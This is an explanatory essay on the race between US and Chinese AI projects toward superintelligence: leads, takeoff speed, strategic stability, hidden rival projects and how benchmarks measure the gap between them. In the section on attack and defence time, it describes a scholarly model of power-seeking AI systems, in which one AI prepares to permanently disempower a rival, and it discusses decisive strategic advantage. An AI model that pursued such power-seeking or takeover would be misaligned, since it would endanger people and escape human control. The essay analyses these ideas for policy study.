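# Strategic stability and undetected rival AI projects in a race to superintelligence

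## What the race is and what rivals need to know about each other

A handful of companies and at least two governments are racing to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Each competitor knows only part of its rivals' progress, because a company can use a new model internally for months before announcing it and a state can keep a whole programme secret. Without knowing where the others stand, developers must decide how fast to go and how much risk to accept, and governments must decide whether to wait, negotiate or interfere.

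The question predates today's AI systems. In 2009 Carl Shulman, who studied the long-run risks of AI, gave a conference paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, in which he asked how states might control an arms race over machines that could rapidly improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the problem at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a project far enough ahead might be able to ignore its rivals. Both were writing about hypothetical machines, but their vocabulary is still used, and most of it needs explaining.

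### Projects, compute and takeoff

A *project* is an organised effort by a company or a state to build the most capable AI it can, whether in a commercial laboratory such as OpenAI or a secret military programme. Every project needs skilled researchers, data and a great deal of *compute*, or computing power, which today comes mostly from specialised AI chips in large data centres. Training a model takes compute because the process repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Experiments to find out which training methods work also take compute, and the amount a project has limits how many copies of a finished model it can run at once. Outsiders have a better chance of counting compute than anything else a project owns, since chips come from a few factories and data centres draw a lot of electricity, while a better training method may be known only to a few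 researchers.

Many writers on the race discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, mostly uses AGI to mean a system that performs a wide range of important tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to superintelligence. Bostrom considered takeoffs lasting hours or days, months or years, and decades or longer.

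The case for a short takeoff starts from the fact that AI research is cognitive work. Once a model can write the code, propose the experiments and interpret the results, a project can use thousands of copies to build the next model, which will then do that research better. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called its outcome an "intelligence explosion".

How much time the loop saves depends on what the copies have to wait for. Suppose human researchers spend half of a 100-day job thinking and coding, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips. An AI that does the first half ten times as fast cuts it from 50 days to 5. The waiting still takes 50 days, so the whole job takes 55 and research goes less than twice as fast. Sceptics of a fast takeoff point to bottlenecks like this. Their opponents usually reply that better AI researchers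 would also learn more from each experiment, which would shorten the waiting too. The question is unsettled, and much of the disagreement about leads stems from it.

### Leads and decisive advantage

A *lead* is how far one project is ahead, measured as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A lead can therefore stay the same while the gap in capability grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader is six months ahead when its models start doing most of its research and triple its pace. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in eighteen months at the old rate. The follower, still moving at the old rate, reaches the point where the leader started. If the follower's pace then triples too, it covers the leader's eighteen months' worth of progress in six months. The lead has been six months throughout, but the gap in capability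 has tripled. A government that learns its project is "six months behind" therefore learns little about that gap unless it also knows how fast the leader is moving.

At the extreme, a lead might bring what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological superiority to achieve complete world domination. Scholars dispute whether AI could give any state such an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable or a defence against nuclear attack perfect. Both tasks are enormously complex and nobody can rehearse them in the real world, while the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon. On this view, AI could give a state a huge economic and conventional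 military advantage without making it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

His argument is strong for systems of roughly human ability but weaker for superintelligence, because it relies on a list of obstacles an attacker would face, and a system far more inventive than any human planner might attack in ways not on the list. His point about rehearsal holds up better, since even a very capable attacker would have to stake everything on a plan it had never tried.

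### Who is racing

The leading US developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists these companies and the chip designer Nvidia as the signatories of a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and study them, but outsiders see only what a company chooses to publish.

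The US government describes the competition as a race. In a November 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), President Donald Trump wrote that America "is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. His administration's AI strategy, the subject of the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), is titled "Winning the Race". In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, Trump attributed the American lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to hold the industry back with "overly burdensome regulation".

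China's position is harder to state. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent Chinese policy focuses largely on spreading AI through the economy, and outside analysts disagree about whether the leadership is aiming at superintelligence at all. American officials who speak of a race are therefore partly guessing that China is in the same one. Western specialists also disagree about what the race is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors note that the contributors share no single definition and that several describe a competition for some unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible. The editors add that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have elsewhere counted five separate races between the United States and China.

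### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in Trump's words (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

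The force's name can mislead because a few days earlier, on 29 September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Eastern Eye explained in *Trump's AI power move*. The force therefore deals with AI in general, including systems well short of what researchers call superintelligence.

Clayton said the force would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play (Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the members held their first official meeting and adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a separate study from the President's Council of Advisers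 on Science and Technology. It is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (civilian applications that also have military or harmful uses), and the control and accountability of models.

The task force also plans a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), according to a White House account of the meeting carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. According to the same account, the members discussed no new laws. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to serve as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group and to coordinate cases that include the misuse of AI by foreign states. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)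 describes this second task force.

The force does not appear to have issued any report by 3 December 2026, when its members met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January.

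US officials should learn more about American laboratories from these measures, but they will not learn how far Chinese laboratories have got, which the administration's case for speed depends on. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said when he took the post, in a remark that Cybernews quoted from the *Wall Street Journal*. Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that it would hinder the United States in its competition with China, NDTV reported. That argument is much stronger if Chinese projects are close behind than if they are years away. The intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees are partly responsible for finding out which is the case.

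### What stability means

*Strategic stability* is a situation in which no side gains by attacking first and none feels forced to race faster. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, and one of these conditions can hold without the other.

Crisis stability means that nobody gains from striking first, even when tension is high. Missile submarines are the standard example. From 1960 the US Navy kept nuclear missiles on submarines hidden at sea, and Soviet planners could not hope to destroy all of them in a surprise attack. The United States would have retaliated with the surviving missiles, so the Soviet Union could not win by striking first. American leaders also had less reason to fire hastily out of fear of losing their weapons on the ground.

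Arms-race stability means that nobody feels pressed to build more, or faster. Missile defence can undermine it. If one state builds interceptors, its rival has to worry that its missiles will no longer get through, and the cheapest response is to build more missiles. The United States developed missiles with several warheads partly in response to Soviet defences around Moscow. The two governments tried to stop the cycle with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two defended sites.

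In an AI race the two kinds of stability could fail together. A project that speeds up because it fears a rival gives that rival an earlier reason to fear being disarmed or dominated, and so to act first. Strategists distinguish between preventive and pre-emptive attacks. A *preventive* attack stops a rival from growing stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A *pre-emptive* attack forestalls one that the attacker believes is imminent. Writers often cite Israel's opening strikes in the war of June 1967 as an example, although historians dispute how imminent the threat was. Wrecking a rival's data centres to keep it from pulling ahead would be preventive. A fast takeoff would make the two harder to tell apart, because a rival might go within weeks from growing stronger to being able to strike.

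All of this could happen even if the feared capability doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. If a government believes that its rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike, it may attack to prevent that, even if engineers would call such a strike impossible. Even if Fearon is right about the physics of nuclear deterrence, the world could still be unstable, because stability also requires leaders to know that he is right and to trust that their rivals know it too.

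### What rivals need to know

Sarah Kreps, who wrote the collection's opening paper, holds that uncertainty of this kind is the main danger. She expects most trouble in a long "pre-AGI zone", in which states know little of each other's capabilities and intentions and so miscalculate. She concludes that a faster race might be safer if it were also more transparent, because it would shorten this ambiguous period and give everyone similar expectations. In the next paper, Miles Brundage argues instead that the pace itself is the danger, because fierce competition rewards companies and countries that cut corners on safety and security, and the harm from cutting corners grows as systems become more powerful. The editors point out that much depends on whether competition also makes rivals less open with one another. If it does, a faster race would lack the transparency that Kreps's argument requires.

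To know where it stands, a project or government would need several facts about its rivals. The capability of a rival's best *internal model*, one that its developer uses but has not released or announced, matters more than the capability of any product on sale. It would also need to know how much compute the rival can use and how fast it is progressing, especially whether its models have begun to speed up its research. There may also be a *hidden project*, one whose existence or location no outsider has discovered. Finally, it would need to know how careful the rival intends to be and what the rival would do with an advantage.

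Even good intelligence on these points arrives late. The *detection lag* is the time between a change in a rival's work and others learning of it. A three-month lag would matter little in a slow takeoff but a great deal in a fast one. Some intelligence will also be wrong. A *false alarm*, a report of a hidden or threatening project where none exists, can lead a government to race or attack just as a true report can.

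How much rivals need to know about each other depends first on the size of the lead. A leader so far ahead that no rival could catch up in time would have little need to know what the others were doing. If the lead is smaller, the next question is whether anyone can measure it, given what projects can hide. Rivals who remain unsure still have to act, so it matters whether doubt makes them more careful, drives them to go faster, or tempts them to attack.

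## When a lead is large enough to ignore rivals

Bostrom's argument that a project could ignore its rivals depends on how long its lead is relative to the takeoff. If the leader gets from human-level AI to superintelligence before any rival begins that transition, no rival will be close when it finishes. A six-month lead could therefore be enormous in a fast takeoff but trivial in a slow one.

### The lead against the length of the takeoff

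Bostrom estimates that the leading project in a strategically important technology has typically been a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. A takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would be shorter than nearly all such leads, so the first project would almost certainly complete its takeoff before the second began. If takeoff lasted many years or decades, longer than almost any lead, several projects would go through it at the same time. With a takeoff of moderate speed, either outcome is possible. Bostrom adds that a large enough lead at the end of takeoff would give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, because its superintelligence could disable competing projects while they were still far weaker.

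His estimate of typical leads comes largely from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
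| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a two-stage weapon like the American one. The Soviet test in 1953 used a more limited design.

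This is a small sample, and all six races involved heavy engineering. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions and large software projects may be more similar to AI, but they offer few clean measurements. He mentions public-key cryptography. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas from the early 1970s but kept them secret, so the academics who discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978 did not know they were behind. He also doubts that leads could shrink to nothing, since even a follower who watches the leader closely may need months to switch to a better approach.

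A moderate takeoff is the hard case. Bostrom considers one that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. The leader could dominate even though the two projects' takeoffs overlap. Suppose progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the *crossover*. Superintelligence then takes only three more months. The leader reaches it in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach its own crossover until month 15.

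So the shape of the takeoff matters as well as its length. Bostrom expresses it as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom calls the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI *optimisation power*, and the system's resistance to improvement *recalcitrance*. Past the crossover, the point at which the AI itself supplies most of that effort, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, but the next doubling takes 7.5 months and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18. A follower one month behind on the same curve would have grown only about 25-fold by then. No real system could follow this curve for long, because it reaches infinity at 18 months, but if progress speeds up anything like this steeply, even a short lead could be decisive.

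### What diffusion takes away

The comparison so far leaves out copying. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, includes a dissent by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. A small group that keeps an invention to itself will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the invention makes it vastly more productive. Usually the group sells or leases the technology first, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

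That figure depends on the project's budget. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends 100 billion dollars a year needs a 100-fold jump. The leading AI companies have grown far beyond the billion-dollar team Christiano had in mind, so the required jump is smaller than it looked in 2014. But a project that large can't hide its existence, and its government can tax it or take it over. In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that others were significantly more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing theirs.

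Bostrom accepts that imitation helps followers catch up with a leader, but he doubts that this effect always grows with the gap. He compares the follower to a cyclist sheltering behind the riders in front. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a project too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries on its own older systems. An AI project might also leak less than a human organisation, because rivals cannot poach or bribe copies of a loyal model.

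A hypothetical example shows how much copying can matter. Suppose capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every 4 months and the leader is 4 months ahead, making it twice as capable as the follower. At a certain threshold, AI takes over enough of the research to make progress 5 times faster. The follower reaches that threshold 4 months after the leader, which by then has made as much progress as 20 months would have brought at the earlier rate. That is five doublings, so the leader is 32 times as capable. If the follower can copy half of that progress, 10 months' worth remains, or two and a half doublings, and the leader is about 5.7 times as capable. Because the follower now also progresses 5 times faster, the remaining gap is a lead of 2 calendar months, down from 4.

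Copying half the progress removes more than four-fifths of the ratio, because capability in this example grows exponentially. A leader relying on its lead therefore has to worry about even partial leaks. The example also assumes that only the leader has the speed-up for 4 months. If the leader sold the models that do the research, the follower could buy the same speed-up on the same day. The follower would then stay 2 times behind, and the lead would shrink from 4 months to less than one.

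### Decisive advantage in a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could dominate even in a slow takeoff, which many people thought ruled this out. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

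Kokotajlo's argument uses Elo ratings, which measure the relative strength of chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. He also guesses that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about 4 months and 3 years, which is not unusual for a technology project.

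The analogy compares whole countries, however. Germany in 1939 had an army, an air force and the industry to supply them, while an AI company three years ahead of its competitors has software and data centres. The company would need time, or a state's help, to turn its knowledge into military power. Kokotajlo also overstates how much industrial-era progress the lead represents. In his sample scenario the lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years. A speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years, and a six-month lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast. He presents the argument as an analogy and says he isn't very confident in it.

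He is more persuasive on how a project could build such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries is ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten projects publish nothing, and that the leader makes 11 discoveries a month while the others make 10 each. After ten months the leader has 110 and each rival has 100. Its lead keeps growing, although it makes only about 11% of the world's discoveries.

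The leading project would have to keep its work secret for that long. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, and they failed. Kokotajlo replies that whole economies leak far more than single projects do, and that spying will not become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research does. Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, yet the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own.

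A project that keeps its discoveries secret must also do without the income from selling them. Kokotajlo notes that AI companies go years without making a profit, and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was at the time losing about a billion dollars a year. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in an economy growing as fast as the one he imagines, competitors who sell their technology could spend the income on more compute, and backers who could afford the leading project one year might be unable to afford it the next. A company can still earn money by selling the use of a model without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and a government can fund a secret project by taxing everyone else's growth. A state-backed project therefore fits Kokotajlo's scenario better than a private company on its own.

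Followers could also unite. In the example with ten projects, the nine followers would together have 900 discoveries if none overlapped, against the leader's 110. Kokotajlo doubts that they could pool their work. He thinks AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than goods are to trade, and that a coalition would have many more people who might leak its discoveries to the leader. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage. Pooling would be easier if progress depends mostly on compute, because governments could combine their companies' data centres fairly quickly. A leader would therefore have to watch for alliances among its followers as well as for their individual progress.

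### Time to attack and time to defend

Whether 32 times or 5.7 times is enough to overpower a rival depends on what the leader can do with the gap before it closes. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein formalised this in a draft on what they call the *polarity problem*, the question of whether a single superintelligence will shape the future or several will. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems. The one that starts first prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the other, and the one that starts later prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

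attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is the time between the starts of the two takeoffs. With a lag of 4 months and a defence that takes 1 month to prepare, the leader wins if it can attack within 5 months. If defence takes longer than attack, it wins whatever the lag.

The condition doesn't include the length of the takeoff, which seems to contradict Bostrom. The length drops out because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both systems take equally long to become able to attack or defend. A fast takeoff could still favour the leader if it ended in a more capable system, which would need less time to attack. The two accounts differ mainly in how they explain the effect of speed.

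Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to turn guesses about these times into the odds of a single winner. Someone who expects the lag to be months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack might put those odds at 92% or more. That figure is only as reliable as the guess that a decisive attack takes days. If the leader had to build weapons, or wait for an army to learn to use them, preparing the attack could take years, and a lead of a few months would matter little.

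The American nuclear monopoly shows that even a revolutionary weapon can take years to provide usable power. The United States was 49 months ahead of the Soviet Union, and prominent intellectuals including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated a first strike or the threat of one. But in mid-1948, almost three years after Hiroshima and with most of the lead gone, the American stockpile held only about 50 bombs. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few dozen bombs probably would not have forced it to submit.

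Armed forces also have to buy new equipment, train people to use it and change how they fight. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), treats states' ability to understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment as one of three dimensions of AI's effect on the balance of power, along with military force and national resources. A state that has slightly weaker models but adapts in one year could be better off than a state that has the best models but takes five. Attacks that need no army, such as disabling a rival's data centres by cyberattack, would avoid much of this delay, so a leader might be able to stop a rival's project long before it could defeat the rival's armed forces.

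Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start timing the defence when the second system completes its takeoff, but the defender may already have missile submarines and other nuclear forces. If Fearon is right that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, a leader could hold a lead of any length and still have to take a nuclear-armed rival into account.

### Leads that widen through the economy

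A lead might also become permanent without any attack. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) describes a leader whose economic gains keep widening the gap until the follower cannot afford any step that would restore the balance. He stresses that this advantage does not by itself let one state coerce another.

His model has two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in hardware. With plenty of hardware, and once the initial head start has faded, the core of it comes down to two equations. In simplified notation, with *x* for the gap in quality and *z* for the gap in use:

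rate of change of *x* = *b* × *z* − *a* × *x*

rate of change of *z* = *c* × *x* − *d* × *z*

Here *a* and *d* measure how fast the follower closes each gap, through imitation for example. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns about building better AI from using it widely, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. If *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*, any lead fades. If *a* × *d* is smaller, even the smallest lead grows exponentially. When AI's self-improvement outweighs imitation, *a* turns negative and the gap widens no matter how weak the other effects are.

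Physical bottlenecks seem to favour the follower, because a leader short of chips can't use its better AI everywhere. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. But a richer leader can spend more on hardware. In the model, when hardware is scarce and capital moves fast, the gaps shrink only if *a* × (*e* − *m*) is greater than *b* × *m*. Here *e* is how fast the follower closes the hardware gap, and *m* is how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware.

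A hardware bottleneck has opposite effects in two of Sytsma's illustrative settings, where a lead keeps growing if *b* × *c* exceeds *a* × *d*. In the first, learning from use is weak. The lead would keep growing with plenty of hardware (0.08 against 0.0225), but scarce hardware keeps it in check (0.01 against 0.015). In the second, learning and reinvestment are both strong, and the lead grows even when hardware is scarce (0.09 against 0.02). The bottleneck then protects the leader, because the follower can't afford to build enough hardware to overcome it.

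Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn values. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and that share was nearly the same for head starts of three months and two years. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made this outcome more common. When capital moved quickly to where it was most productive, its share of simulations rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. In this model, the forces acting on a lead determine whether it lasts, and its initial size mainly affects how far it has grown by a given date.

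The shares of runs depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, but he sampled the parameter that determines this uniformly from a range in which almost two-thirds of the values make progress self-reinforcing. The top of that range depends on his assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would remain after rivals imitated it, for which he has no direct evidence. The model also treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour and leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI.

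Even the runs with self-reinforcing AI progress took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, which gives a follower time to respond. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supplies once the leader is five times richer. Moderate restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of those with it. A leader could safely disregard such countermeasures only if its AI was already speeding up its own improvement.

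### How to tell whether a lead is compounding

A leading project could ignore its rivals only if its AI sped up its research by more than the rivals' AI sped up theirs. Rivals can buy access to many of the same models, so this advantage has to come from unreleased models or from using similar models better.

The share of its research that a project hands to AI is also a poor guide to its speed, because waiting for experiments limits the gain. To reach the fivefold acceleration in the invented example, AI would have to eliminate four-fifths of the total research time, including the waiting. Sytsma relies on an estimate by Eth and Davidson that automating AI research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast. That range includes the fivefold figure, but the estimate assumes that AI has already taken over the research, and nobody has yet been able to check it against such a case.

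Sytsma advises governments to watch both model capability and the forces that widen a gap: how fast AI use is growing, how much of the income goes back into hardware, and how much developers learn from wide use. He also warns that a follower that waits for definitive evidence may no longer be able to respond effectively. A follower that heeds this warning will act on weaker evidence, so a leader could face countermeasures before anyone has shown that its lead is compounding.

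### What a leader would have to know

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their simple model that each AI knows which of them started first. A real project may not know this. Its lead depends on how far behind its closest rival is, and that rival may be a project it has never heard of. If a hidden project is a month behind, the leader has only a one-month lead, even if the ten rivals it knows about are all a year behind.

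A leader that measures its own speed perfectly could still misjudge its lead by a few months because of an undiscovered rival, and that mistake could be serious. In the invented example, a leader that believes it is 4 months ahead expects to be 32 times ahead when its rival crosses the threshold. If an undiscovered project is only 1 month behind, the leader will have gained just 5 months' worth of ordinary progress when that project crosses the threshold, and will be about 2.4 times ahead of it.

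The leader would also need to know how much of its work rivals are copying, which it may learn only when a copy appears, and whether those rivals could join forces. If a rival is a state, the leader would have to judge how quickly it could turn its better AI into usable power and whether the state's existing weapons would still work. Even if these judgements all favoured the leader, it would still need to know what rivals would do if they realised they were losing, because a nuclear-armed government can attack before the takeoff is over.

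## How quickly followers catch up

Measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates depend heavily on which abilities an evaluator tests, and they cover only models that developers release. They also do not show how followers stay so close with far less compute, which affects how long a leader can expect to stay ahead.

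### What the measurements show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines the results of many *benchmarks*, or standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap is the time since that date. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it scores higher in 5% of the recalculations that allow for random error. When the researchers required the open model to have a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

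The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI found that two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. One, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, each testing one skill. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack alone, it matched only a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It cautions that the newer figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. In October, according to Epoch AI's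 *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests.

Testers and developers can disagree widely about how far a model trails the leaders. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the gap looked like two months. DeepSeek itself put the model 3 to 6 months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

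The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a set of competition maths problems, CAISI found that DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. A test on which every good model scores near 100% can't show much of a gap, and developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap, because some evaluators run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

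The gap between Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model, announced on 16 July 2026, and the leading American models depends heavily on the ability measured. Kimi K3 beat them at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page, and this result gave Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) its headline. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01, puts the model only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives a lot of weight to everyday coding and office tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index.

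Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The release therefore gives a company worried about losing customers more reason for concern than a government worried about cyberattacks.

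### Why a gap in scores is not a lead

Converting a gap in scores into a gap in time requires knowing how fast the follower's score is rising. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. According to scaling01's estimates, OpenAI's score rises by 14 points a year and Anthropic's by 25. A follower would gain 8 points in about seven months at OpenAI's rate and in less than four at Anthropic's.

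Most published gaps are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas a lead is how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if the follower keeps repeating the leader's progress after a fixed delay, but they can be very different if the leader has just jumped ahead. By extending the trend of Chinese models, scaling01 estimated that they would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. Moonshot's own trend, which is steeper, gave 8.6 months. Both estimates are much longer than the backward-looking gap of about five months.

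The lag also depends on the starting date. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. The March 2027 estimate implies a lag of more than a year from that February date.

Released models are a poor sample of what each side has. Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public test results. Leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Chinese companies may do so too. Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases, so the gap between open and closed models could widen even if the gap between the two countries did not. A secret state project wouldn't appear in any of these figures.

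### Learning from the leader

A follower can often rebuild an advance from published papers, from what researchers tell each other, or by hiring people who worked on it. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower can stop exploring dead ends. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. Some used several times less compute.

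Ho doubts that this kind of copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would still have to train its own, which might take three months. The leader can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their methods and weights. Researchers also move in both directions, and leading American companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could simply copy other companies' results.

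Followers gain more from *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model took only about 4 billion.

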